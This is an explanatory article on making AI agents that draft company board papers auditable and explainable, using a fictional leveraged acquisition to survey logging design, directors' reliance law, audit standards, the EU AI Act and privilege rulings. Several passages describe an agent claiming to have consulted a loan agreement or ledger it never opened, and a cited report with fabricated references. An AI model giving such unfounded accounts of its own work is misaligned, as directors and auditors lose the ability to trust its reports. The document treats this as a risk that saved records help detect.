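# Auditability and explainability of AI agents that support company directors

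## The agent, the board and the two requirements

A board decision-support agent is software that analyses a company's finances and drafts a paper for the directors to read before they vote. It is built around a large language model, a program that generates text from a prompt. The agent works towards a goal in several steps, choosing and calling software tools as it goes, whereas a language model alone answers once. For a question about an acquisition, it might query the accounting ledger, search a loan agreement and run a forecasting program before producing a page of prose and a table.

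Directors who rely on that page need the system behind it to be auditable and explainable. It is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone else to reconstruct and check what it did. It is explainable if someone can account for its outputs in terms that the person relying on them understands.

Some boards already use AI for data analysis, scenario modelling, risk monitoring and preparing board books (the papers directors receive before a meeting), according to a lawyers' guide for directors on Mondaq, a legal-commentary site. The directors keep the vote and the legal duties that come with it. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, claimed in May 2014 to have gone further by appointing an algorithm called VITAL to its board. The firm's managing partner later said that VITAL was an observer without a vote, and several commentators dismissed the appointment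 as a publicity stunt.

### An acquisition as the example

The board of Tarnbeck, a fictional manufacturer of industrial pumps, must decide whether to borrow money to buy Osmere, a fictional valve maker. Tarnbeck's annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) is 50m euros. That figure includes 3m that Tarnbeck spent on restructuring during the year, which management added back because it judged that the cost would not recur. Osmere's EBITDA is 20m. After the purchase, the combined group would have net debt (borrowings less cash) of 200m.

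The loan agreement contains a leverage covenant, a condition that caps net debt as a multiple of EBITDA. The cap is 3.5 times. On the base figures:

leverage = net debt / EBITDA = 200 / (50 + 20) = 2.86

The group would stay inside the covenant until EBITDA fell to about 57.1m (200 divided by 3.5), 18% below the combined 70m. Without the add-back, EBITDA is 67m, leverage is 2.99, and the cushion shrinks from 12.9m to 9.9m. Whether the add-back counts depends on how the loan agreement defines EBITDA. A director who sees only "2.86" in a table cannot tell that someone had to decide whether to include the add-back.

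### The parts of the agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no consensus on what defines an AI agent. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) gives a typical description of an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) combined with planning, tool use and memory. IMDA lists the same parts, along with instructions and the protocols that connect an agent to other software. In its May 2026 revision, it added controls and logging to the core components of an agent.

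*Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as stateless and stochastic, meaning that it samples a fresh answer on every call and retains nothing beyond what the surrounding software puts back into the prompt. This software, called the harness, runs the loop. At each step it selects the text that goes into the prompt, presents the available tools, executes the call that the model generates, enforces permissions, and appends the result before requesting the next step. Apart from what the model absorbed in training, the text in the prompt is all the information it had at that step, so an auditor who has only the saved answer is missing most of the evidence behind it.

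Tarnbeck's finance department wrote the instructions, a standing text included in every prompt that requires the agent to use the group accounts, report leverage against the covenant and state the assumptions. Data connections give the agent access to the ledger, the folder of loan agreements and the data room, which is the store of documents that a seller opens to a bidder. The tools are the programs that the agent can call through those connections, plus a calculator and a scenario model that recomputes the forecast under a different assumption. A tool call is a single request to one of these tools, with its inputs and returned result. Memory holds notes from earlier work, such as the growth rate that the finance director preferred last quarter. The last part is the paper, which is the only part that most directors will see.

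IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how far it can decide its own steps. Tarnbeck's agent has a small action-space, because it can read the ledger but cannot post an entry or make a payment. It has more autonomy, because nobody prescribes which accounts it queries or which scenarios it runs. Any harm it does will therefore come from the information it selects and the wording it uses in a document on which a handful of people base a 200m decision.

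### From a director's question to the board paper

Suppose that two weeks before the meeting a non-executive director asks whether the group would still meet the covenant if demand weakened. The finance director passes the question to the agent.

1. The harness joins the question to the standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model generates a short plan and a first tool call, a query for Tarnbeck's EBITDA over the last twelve months. The harness runs it against the ledger, which returns 50m with the add-back on a separate line.
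3. Further calls fetch Osmere's 20m from the data room and the covenant clause from the loan agreement.
4. The calculator returns 2.86.
5. The model generates inputs for the scenario model, say a fall in sales volume. The harness runs the program several times and appends the results to the prompt.
6. The model drafts the paper. The finance director edits it, and the company secretary puts it in the board book.

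A run is everything from the request to the agent's final output. The path is the ordered sequence of tool calls within a run. A log is the time-ordered record of what happened in the run, which the company keeps for later inspection. The finance director's edits come after the run, so a log of the run alone will not show them. Because the model samples afresh each time, a second run on the same question may take another path. It might skip the loan agreement and reuse a figure of 3.5 from memory, and the resulting paper could still look identical to the first.

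Older tools do not have this problem to the same degree. A dashboard displays the results of the same preselected queries every morning. In a spreadsheet model, an analyst has laid out the calculation, and a reviewer can click on the cell that holds 2.86 and read the formula. A chatbot gives one reply to each question. *Decoding agentic AI for time-poor directors* (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2025), an article for the Australian Institute of Company Directors, gives the example of a bank's chatbot that answers a question about an account balance from a knowledge base.

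An agent determines its steps as it runs, so reviewing its set-up beforehand settles less than it would for a spreadsheet. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a configuration shows only what an agent could do, so finding out what it did requires a run record. The difference from a spreadsheet is still one of degree, since most company deployments, according to IMDA, mix fixed rules with some autonomy. Tarnbeck, for example, could hard-code the leverage formula and leave the choice of scenarios to the model.

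### Why directors cannot check by watching

A board meets perhaps every month or two and reads what management sends it. By the time the Tarnbeck paper arrives, the run has been over for days. IMDA describes a range of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to a person who only observes, with an audit possible afterwards. Tarnbeck's finance team can choose its place on that range, but the directors fall outside it because they see none of the steps. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, which limits live supervision even by the finance team.

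Closer supervision by the finance team would also not stop management, which may want the deal, from choosing the paper that best supports it. If the finance director ran the agent five times and sent the board only the most favourable paper, that paper would contain no trace of the other four. The directors therefore have to base their check on retained evidence, and they usually need somebody who can read it for them, such as an internal auditor or an outside adviser.

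A stateless model retains nothing from a run, so Garaca Djurdjevic's comparison of agentic AI to a junior executive fails here, though directors will find it natural. A director can ask a junior executive why she left out the restructuring costs, and she should remember. If someone asks the model the same question three months later, it generates new text from whatever the harness supplies that day.

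### What the two requirements mean, and what they do not

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability, the goal, means being able to establish whether rules were followed and who answers for the outcome. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible. Auditing is the work a person does to reconstruct behaviour from the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, sets a similar standard for agents, requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify decisions and actions both during and after execution. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) counts organisational processes as part of auditability, along with technical features. That seems right for a company, because even a perfect log is of little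 use to an auditor who has no permission to open it.

The word "enough" in the definition matters because a log can cover an action without making it recoverable. Nian and colleagues give the case of an agent that calls a database, where the log records the call but omits the query and the returned data. At Tarnbeck, such a log would show that the agent consulted the ledger at 14:02, but not whether the ledger returned 50m or 47m. How much is enough also depends on what somebody wants to check. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The agent's analysis is reliable" fails that test because it specifies none of these. "Every EBITDA figure in the May paper came from the ledger, under version 2 of the reporting policy"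 could pass once Tarnbeck also names the records and the decision rule.

Zhao asks who writes the records because they must also be "trustworthy". If the finance department can edit a log without being noticed, that log is weak evidence about the department.

Definitions of explainability vary more. *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, defines it as the extent to which a human can receive an explanation of a model's output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, distinguishes explainability, which concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, from interpretability, which concerns the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. Directors mostly need interpretability. They want to know what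 2.86 is based on and what would raise it above 3.5, and an account of the model's internal arithmetic would not help with either. The definition used here covers both senses and requires an explanation to be adequate for the person who relies on the output, so one that satisfies an engineer may still be inadequate for a board.

An explanation can be clear to every director and still be wrong about how the agent produced its output. Such an explanation may be plausible, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't identify what actually produced the output.

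Accountability requires more than auditability. The log may show that somebody approved the paper under the finance director's account, but the company still needs a rule that makes the approver answerable. Zhao adds that even complete records cannot show what the approver understood or intended.

Observability is the ability to see a system's internal events while it runs. It is easy to confuse with auditability because both involve logs. Tarnbeck's IT staff might watch response times, error messages and tool names on a screen and delete them after a week, which is enough to keep the service running. Nian and colleagues point out that a monitoring dashboard can record prompts and tool names but omit approvals, the caller's identity and protection against tampering, all of which an auditor may need.

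Accuracy is separate from both auditability and explainability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists "valid and reliable" apart from "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". If a clerk had entered Tarnbeck's earnings wrongly, a fully auditable run would reproduce the error and a clear explanation would repeat it, though the record would give the company a way to find the mistake. The agent could also print the correct figure of 2.86 without anyone being able to show where it came from.

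### One without the other

Suppose Tarnbeck's agent makes 400 tool calls, and the log records each one in full, with its inputs, results and timestamps. The run is auditable, because a specialist could reconstruct it from the log in a week. But it is unexplained to the directors who have to vote. They receive the log as an appendix of several thousand lines, and none of them can say why the paper uses 50m for Tarnbeck's earnings rather than 47m.

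Now suppose the paper contains one good paragraph instead of the appendix. It states that leverage is 2.86, that this figure adds back 3m of one-off restructuring costs in line with the loan agreement, and that EBITDA would have to fall by 18% to breach the covenant. Any director can follow this reasoning and challenge it. But Tarnbeck kept no log, so nobody can establish whether the agent ever opened the loan agreement. The agent may have written "in line with the loan agreement" based on a tool result, or only because such paragraphs tend to include that phrase.

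Something similar happened in 2025, when Deloitte produced a report for an Australian government department on the handling of welfare payments. Garaca Djurdjevic recounts that the report contained fabricated academic references and non-existent court quotes, and that Deloitte later disclosed it had drafted parts with a generative AI tool. The case involved a drafting tool, not necessarily an agent, and provides little information about what records Deloitte kept. It does show that a report can look professional and reach a client even when some of its sources don't exist. Outsiders can look up an academic reference, but they have no access to Tarnbeck's ledger.

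### Why both belong in the design

Six months after the purchase, Tarnbeck's lenders dispute the 3m add-back, and the board wants to know what information the agent had. The finance team repeats the ledger query, but the accountants have since restated the year, so the query returns the restated figures. Running the agent again only produces a new sample of its output. The board can find out what the agent had only if the harness saved the returned data during the original run.

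Nian and colleagues argue that auditability should be a design requirement from the start, because later recovery depends on whatever record survives and cannot add fields that the system never captured. Zhao illustrates the same limit with a hypothetical case about a firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's log lacks an identifier for one email, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for the corresponding hour. The auditor cannot determine whether the email complied with the policy and has to record the question as undecidable.

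Nian and colleagues report a partial exception. In experiments with groups of four to six agents, an auditor working from the final text, without logs, attributed 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. The method depends on statistical signals embedded while the text is being generated, so developers still have to plan for it in advance. It identifies which agent wrote a passage but does not recover what a database returned. Most of the evidence in *Auditable Agents* comes from its authors' own tools, and they have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system. The point about missing fields does not depend on that evidence, though, because it follows from the definition of a record.

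An analyst can improve the explanation of a run a month later if the full record was saved, but a later explanation can't replace a ledger result that nobody saved. The Tarnbeck directors vote on a fixed date, however, and an explanation that arrives after the vote can't inform their decision. The agent's designers therefore have to make sure that the evidence is saved during the run and that the explanation reaches the directors in time for the board meeting.

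## What company law, financial controls and AI rules require

Company law in Delaware, Australia, the UK and South Africa does not specifically require a company to keep an AI agent's log. It imposes a duty of care on directors and gives them some protection when they rely on other people's work. Both matter to anyone voting on the Tarnbeck paper. Financial-reporting rules apply to the agent only when its figures are used in published accounts. The US guidance on bank models and the EU's AI Act, which are often cited in discussions of AI governance, do not cover most board planning. Tarnbeck has no stated home country, so its case can be considered under each of these systems.

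### Reliance in Delaware and Australia

Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, allows only natural persons to sit on a board under section 141(b) of its *General Corporation Law*, so an algorithm like VITAL could not be a director there. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements that its officers, employees or board committees present. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on what any other person presents, if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

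Directors have this protection in addition to the business judgment rule, under which Delaware courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that the board was grossly negligent in informing itself. The Delaware Supreme Court found such negligence in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), where the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a 20-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. The directors invoked section 141(e), but the court said that the section does not cover blind reliance, and that the presentation did not count as a report because the chief executive barely knew the terms of the agreement he was describing.

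Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act sets narrower limits on whom a director may rely on: an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent, a professional adviser or expert, a fellow director or officer acting within their authority, or a committee on which the director did not serve. The director must rely in good faith and only after independently assessing the information. A court then treats the reliance as reasonable unless the other side proves otherwise. A law-journal article by Byrne dates the section to 1999, before which courts considered reliance only as part of the underlying duty.

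Mondaq's *Crown directors dealt a winning hand as ASIC backs off* gives an example of what good faith rules out: a director feeds an adviser incomplete information to get the advice he wants. An agent makes much the same behaviour very easy, because an executive director could rerun Tarnbeck's agent with more optimistic assumptions until the covenant test passed.

The protection can work when the advisers are human and the director is candid with them. The regulator ASIC (the Australian Securities and Investments Commission) sued Paul Ryan, a director of Dixon Advisory, in August 2023. According to the law firm Holding Redlich, the main issue was whether he had honestly and reasonably relied on legal and restructuring advice, and the court found that he had. *The duty of care and diligence revisited*, a commentary by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, adds the usual limit that directors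 lose the protection if they know, or should know, of facts that make the advice unsafe to rely on.

### Whether a person must stand behind the agent's work

These provisions protect directors who rely on people. An AI agent is not a person, so a director who relies on one is arguably protected only if a person validated its work.

The first two steps are well supported. Tarnbeck's agent is not legally an employee or officer, and both statutes treat an expert as someone whose professional competence a director can assess. The vendor of the underlying model is a legal person, but it sells a general product and knows nothing about Tarnbeck's loan agreement. A non-executive director who consulted the agent on his own laptop and voted based on its answer could not name a person as his source.

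The conclusion goes further than the wording. Delaware law also protects reliance on "the records of the corporation" without specifying who made them, and section 224 of the same statute allows a company to keep its records in electronic databases. The 50m in Tarnbeck's ledger is such a record. A forecast generated by the agent is much harder to classify as one, even if somebody saved it to the company's server.

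Section 141(e) also does not require an officer to check the tools behind a report. Its wording covers a non-executive who relies in good faith on a paper that the finance director presents as his own, even if the finance director recalculated nothing. Checking still matters indirectly, because a non-executive who knows that the finance director forwards the agent's drafts unread will struggle to show good faith and, in Australia, also a reasonable belief that the finance director is reliable. This reading is supported by Van Gorkom, where the directors lost their protection partly because the presenter did not know the document.

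A director does not breach her duty merely by falling outside these sections. In Delaware she can still rely on the business judgment rule, and in Australia she loses only a presumption. She could defend herself, for example, by showing that she opened the loan agreement, read the definition of EBITDA and redid the division.

Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argued that even directors with a personal interest in a transaction should have the defence if they reasonably relied on expert advice in good faith. That would not help Tarnbeck's finance director much if he sat on the board, because he commissioned the run and edited the result, and could hardly describe it as someone else's advice.

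The argument therefore works better as practical advice than as a rule of law. A board is in a stronger position when a named, competent employee has checked the agent's paper and can answer questions about it. This is an inference from statutes and from cases about human advisers, because none of these rulings concerned an AI agent.

### What directors have to do themselves

Validation by people is also not always enough. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), decided by the Federal Court of Australia, concerned the accounts of Centro, a property group. A qualified chief financial officer had overseen the accounts, management had recommended them, and the auditor PwC had cleared them. But they classified about A$1.5bn of short-term debt as non-current and omitted guarantees of about US$1.75bn that the group had given after the balance date. Staff had found a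 classification error after the preliminary report, but neither they nor PwC told the board. Justice Middleton accepted these facts and described the directors as intelligent and conscientious, but still held that each of them had breached the duty of care.

The judge reasoned that the directors already had the knowledge they needed to notice the problem. They knew from earlier board papers when the group's debts fell due, and a note in the accounts set out in plain English which debts counted as current. A director who read the statements with this in mind would have asked why the debt was misclassified. An auditor with over 40 years' experience testified that non-executive directors rarely catch such failures. The judge agreed that this might be so but did not accept it as an excuse.

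The judgment doesn't require directors to verify every figure, and the regulator never claimed that it should. The judge added that the case did not concern data of a type outside each director's own knowledge. The case was also about financial statements, which Australian law requires each director to approve. A paper about buying Osmere has no such status, although a 200m decision seems to be the kind of important matter on which directors cannot substitute management's advice for their own attention.

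If the same reasoning applied to Tarnbeck, a director who had approved the restructuring budget would be expected to connect it with the 3m add-back, which she could do only if the paper disclosed the add-back. The duty therefore supports explainability more directly than auditability, since it depends on the paper stating its assumptions in words that a director can compare with what she already knows.

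A log of 400 tool calls in the appendix would not fulfil that duty, and might make things worse. Centro's directors also complained about the volume of material they received. One board pack had more than 1,180 pages, and the year's financial statements had over 3,000. The Federal Court of Australia said that a board can control the information it receives, and that volume could not excuse a failure to read the financial statements, though it might excuse a failure to read less significant documents. Tarnbeck's chair could therefore ask for one page of assumptions.

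Auditability helps the directors after a decision has gone badly. A wrong forecast is not in itself negligence. The court in Healey quoted an earlier judgment that directors should be assessed on the circumstances at the time, without hindsight. The business judgment rule in section 180 of Australia's *Corporations Act 2001* (AustLII) also requires directors to have informed themselves to the extent they reasonably believed appropriate. If demand for pumps collapsed and the group breached its covenant, a saved run would show which scenarios the agent had produced and which of them reached the board.

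### The UK and South Africa

The UK's Companies Act 2006 has no counterpart to section 141(e) or section 189. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. Section 174 requires the care of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge expected of someone in the role, and raises that standard if the director knows more. A Tarnbeck director who used to be a corporate treasurer must therefore use that experience when reviewing the leverage table. Directors may take advice and delegate work, and section 1157 allows a court to excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably. But a director who let the agent's recommendation decide their vote would risk breaching section 173, even if the recommendation was sound.

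South Africa's Companies Act 2008 lets directors rely on certain people: employees they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent, professional advisers, and board committees. The country's governance code sets it apart. The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa* (2025) asks boards to see that their organisation's use of AI adheres to values that include accountability, transparency and explainability. It also calls for clear accountability for AI outputs, and for human oversight and override mechanisms in proportion to the risk. Separately, it asks boards to consider periodic assurance over the organisation's technology.

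King V applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *King V Code enhances principles regarding AI Governance and Cyber Risks* (2025). It comes closer than any of the company statutes to explicitly requiring an explainable agent, but its practices are only recommended. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) notes that no South African law expressly mandates board oversight of AI, although existing laws and standards require it indirectly. King V doesn't define explainability or specify any record, so if Tarnbeck were South African, it would have to decide for itself what satisfies the code.

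### Internal control over financial reporting

If Tarnbeck were listed in New York, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 would require its management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion. These controls provide reasonable assurance about the published financial statements. An internal paper on whether to buy Osmere is not a financial statement, so section 404 would not apply to it merely because it contains financial figures.

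The requirements change if the same calculation is used in the accounts. A covenant breach at year end can require a company to reclassify long-term debt as current, the classification that Centro got wrong. If Tarnbeck's accountants used the agent to conclude that leverage was 2.86 and the covenant had not been breached, the agent would become part of financial reporting. An agent would also become part of financial reporting if its forecasts were used to support the value of the goodwill recorded on the purchase of Osmere.

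In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, requires auditors to obtain enough relevant and reliable evidence. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and originals are more reliable than copies. When the company produced the information itself, the auditor must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure this. Asking staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works.

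An auditor applying these rules to the agent would want the ledger query, the 50m it returned, the relevant clause of the loan agreement, and evidence that someone with authority reviewed the add-back. The agent's written explanation of how it reached 2.86 would be weaker evidence than an employee's answer, which the standard already treats as insufficient for that purpose.

Under another PCAOB standard, AS 2201, auditing conventional software takes less work than auditing people. An auditor who has tested a fully automated control once can rely on that test in later years if the program has not changed and the controls over changes and access are working. The reasoning is that an unchanged formula that divided correctly last year will do so this year. This approach would suit Tarnbeck's calculator but not the model's choice of which accounts to query, which can differ between two runs even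 when the program has not changed. Hard-coding the leverage formula would therefore reduce the audit work.

The PCAOB requires auditors to keep their working papers for seven years. This rule does not require Tarnbeck to keep every agent log that long, but a company whose reported figures depend on an agent's run would be unwise to discard the log of that run before the auditor has seen it.

### Bank guidance on models

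The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, jointly issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, and it was the standard reference on checking financial models for 15 years. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists SR 11-7 among the rescinded documents. The Federal Reserve's number for the replacement is SR 26-2, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy Charles River Associates.

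The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, places generative and agentic AI models outside the guidance's scope, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software not based on such theories.

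If Tarnbeck were a bank, its agent's scenario model might well meet the regulators' definition of a model, because it applies economic assumptions to produce a forecast. The division that gives 2.86 would count as simple arithmetic. The language model that chose the scenarios and wrote up the result would be out of scope altogether, which is odd because it has more discretion than either of the others.

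Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that non-compliance with it will not lead to supervisory criticism. But KPMG's *Model Risk Management* says supervisors can still object where poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must now work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI. The agencies promised a request for information on the subject "in the near future", and CRA still described it as planned on 9 July 2026.

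None of this has ever bound a pump manufacturer such as Tarnbeck. SR 11-7 applied only to banks and has been withdrawn, so a consultant would be wrong to tell Tarnbeck's board that it requires a validated agent. Tarnbeck could still borrow the practices that the guidance recommends, such as testing whether a model's design makes sense and comparing its forecasts with what later happened.

### The EU AI Act

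The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties seem closely suited to this problem. The Act divides them between the provider, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | What it requires for a high-risk system | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Provider |
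| 13 | Deployers can interpret the output, with instructions that state the system's capabilities and limits | Provider |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, disregard or override its output, and stop it | Provider, through design and measures for the deployer |
| 19 | Logs under the provider's control last at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Competent people oversee the system, someone monitors its operation, and logs under the deployer's control last at least six months | Deployer |

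These duties do not apply yet. The main start date was originally 2 August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

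Postponement makes little difference to Tarnbeck, because Annex III does not list planning support for a board. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The closest entry is the assessment of creditworthiness, but it concerns natural persons, so calculating whether a manufacturer can carry 200m of debt falls outside it. The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not help the directors either, since it belongs to people significantly affected by a decision based on a listed system.

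An agent can come under Annex III when its task changes. Suppose that after the purchase the board asks which of Osmere's employees to keep, and the agent ranks them by performance. Annex III includes systems intended for decisions on terminating employment or for evaluating workers. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work, but never one that profiles individuals. Because Tarnbeck's finance department built the agent, Tarnbeck would probably be both provider and deployer and have every duty in the table.

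A company outside the articles' scope can still use them as a template for what to ask of a vendor, but their six-month minimum for keeping logs would be a poor retention policy. Tarnbeck's run took place before the purchase, and its lenders first disputed the add-back six months after the purchase. A company that deleted its logs at the minimum would have lost the record of the run shortly before the dispute began.

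### Prompts and logs in litigation

The other side in a lawsuit can use the same record as the board to check the agent. The lenders would like to see any draft in which the agent questioned the add-back. Whether they can depends on the court's disclosure rules and on privilege, the right to withhold certain communications. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The separate work product doctrine protects material that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, prepares in anticipation of litigation.

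Judge Jed Rakoff considered both in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), a ruling of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to prepare reports on his possible defence after he received a grand jury subpoena. Federal agents later seized about 31 documents recording those exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege, partly because his prompts included information from them and he later sent them the results.

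The judge rejected the privilege claim. He considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat it. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and outputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. And Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice, since nobody had directed him to use it and Claude disclaims giving any. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product claim failed because he had prepared the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

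According to Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), the court applied principles that have nothing to do with technology, so some commentary overstated the ruling by taking it to mean that any use of generative AI forfeits privilege. Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications* (2026) stresses that Heppner used a consumer version of Claude. The judge also said that if counsel had directed the work, Claude "might arguably" have resembled a trained professional who can act as a lawyer's agent within the privilege.

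Courts may also disagree about work product. Judge Rakoff declined to follow a 2021 decision from his own district, Shih v. Petal Card, which had not required a lawyer to direct the work. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with Warner v. Gilbarco, which it describes as protecting AI-assisted work product. This one-line wiki entry is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Venable's view that AI use alone does not determine whether work product is protected.

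Judge Rakoff cited two earlier rulings from the copyright litigation against OpenAI in the same district. A 2025 decision held that a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers is not privileged where there is no attorney-client relationship. An order of 5 January 2026 observed that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to an AI platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business.

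Tarnbeck would have a weak claim to privilege over its original run in such a court. An enterprise contract that barred the vendor from training on or sharing the data would address the confidentiality objection, but the finance director's question about leverage would still not be a request for legal advice. The company should assume that an opponent could obtain the prompts, tool results and drafts. If its general counsel later directs a new analysis to defend the add-back, the company would have a much stronger claim to privilege over that second run, but the status of the first would not change.

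### What to keep and for how long

Tarnbeck could erase every run after 30 days and keep only the final paper. This is generally lawful if no specific duty requires the records and no dispute is in view, but it deprives the directors of their best evidence that they were properly informed. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should anticipate litigation. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the lost records, the court may presume that they were unfavourable. Tarnbeck would therefore have to stop deleting runs as soon as the lenders' first letter arrives, and perhaps earlier.

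Keeping every record indefinitely also creates legal risks. The data room may contain personal information about Osmere's staff, and EU data-protection law does not allow a company to keep such information longer than it needs it. A sentence that the model generated by chance in an abandoned draft can also look like an admission when a claimant quotes it.

A reasonable middle course is for Tarnbeck to keep full records of all runs on questions that went to the board, including runs whose results nobody used, and to delete everyday queries on a fixed schedule. Lawyers may prefer to discard the unused runs, but the board needs them to detect a finance director who sent it only the most favourable paper. The retention period should cover the time in which a dispute could arise. For a covenant, that means the life of the loan plus the time the lenders have to sue, which is six years for an ordinary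 contract claim in England.

Where a company keeps the record also affects who can obtain it. Since amendments in March 2025, section 220 of Delaware's statute has listed the books and records that a shareholder with a proper purpose may inspect. The list includes materials that the board received in connection with its decisions, so it would cover the Tarnbeck paper. It would not normally cover the agent's log unless somebody attached the log to the board book. Adding several thousand lines of the log as an appendix could therefore give shareholders access to material that would otherwise be hard for them to obtain.

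Tarnbeck's retention schedule does not control copies held elsewhere. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI said that the order did not affect its enterprise customers, or business customers whose contracts provided for no retention. Tarnbeck needs to know which type of contract it signed before it promises its board that a draft has been deleted.

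## Recording what the agent did

The harness is better placed than the language model to log a run, because it executes every tool call and receives every result. Each time it does so, it sends an event, a small structured record, to the log. The model should not write the log of its own run, because it can generate the sentence "I checked the ledger" even if no query took place.

A full history of the board paper needs events from the document system too, because the finance director edits and approves the draft outside the harness. Events from the ledger's own database also help, since it can keep a separate list of the queries it ran.

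Ideally the harness writes one event before each call and another after it. If the ledger crashes between the two, the unmatched first event shows that a call began and never finished. A harness that writes only after successful calls would leave no record of the attempt.

### A sample record

The table shows what the finished record of Tarnbeck's ledger query might contain. Its last column compares the record with OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for generative AI. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. "General field" marks an item that OpenTelemetry covers in the part of its standard that applies to all software.

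| Field | Ledger query at Tarnbeck | In the generative AI list? |
|---|---|---|
| Run and event | Run 19, event 4 | General field |
| Triggered by | Event 2, a model call | General field |
| Start and end | 12 May 2026, 14:02:07.3 to 14:02:07.8 | General field |
| Requested by | Finance director's account | General field |
| Agent | Board-paper agent, version 1.4 | Yes |
| Model requested | model-a | Yes |
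| Model that answered | model-a, March 2026 version | Yes |
| Instructions | Version 2, full text saved with the run | Yes |
| Tool | Ledger query | Yes |
| Arguments | Tarnbeck, EBITDA, 12 months to 30 April 2026 | Yes |
| Result | 50.0m euros, including a restructuring add-back of 3.0m | Yes |
| Error | None | General field |
| Retry | Second attempt, after event 3 timed out | No |
| Approval | Not required for read-only queries | No |
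| Hash of previous record | 8c41...d7 | No |
| Hash of this record | 2fe9...06 | No |

Some of these fields look redundant but are needed when somebody disputes the run. Without the retry field, an auditor would see two ledger queries a few seconds apart and might suspect someone had repeated the query to get a better number. The record has two fields for the model because a company often requests a model by a general name and the vendor decides which version runs.

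The result field holds the value itself. To save space or protect confidential figures, Tarnbeck could instead store only a hash, a short code that a program computes from the data. An auditor who found a copy of the result elsewhere could check it against the hash, but could not read the figure of 50m from the hash alone.

Every event in the run has the run number 19 and a pointer to the event that triggered it. An auditor can use these to rebuild the run as a tree, with the finance director's request at the top, the model calls below it, and each tool call below the model call that generated it. As Nian and colleagues point out, the tree doesn't show what each step relied on. The 50 entered into the calculator could have come from event 4 or from the agent's memory. The auditor has to infer which, unless the system also links each figure to its source.

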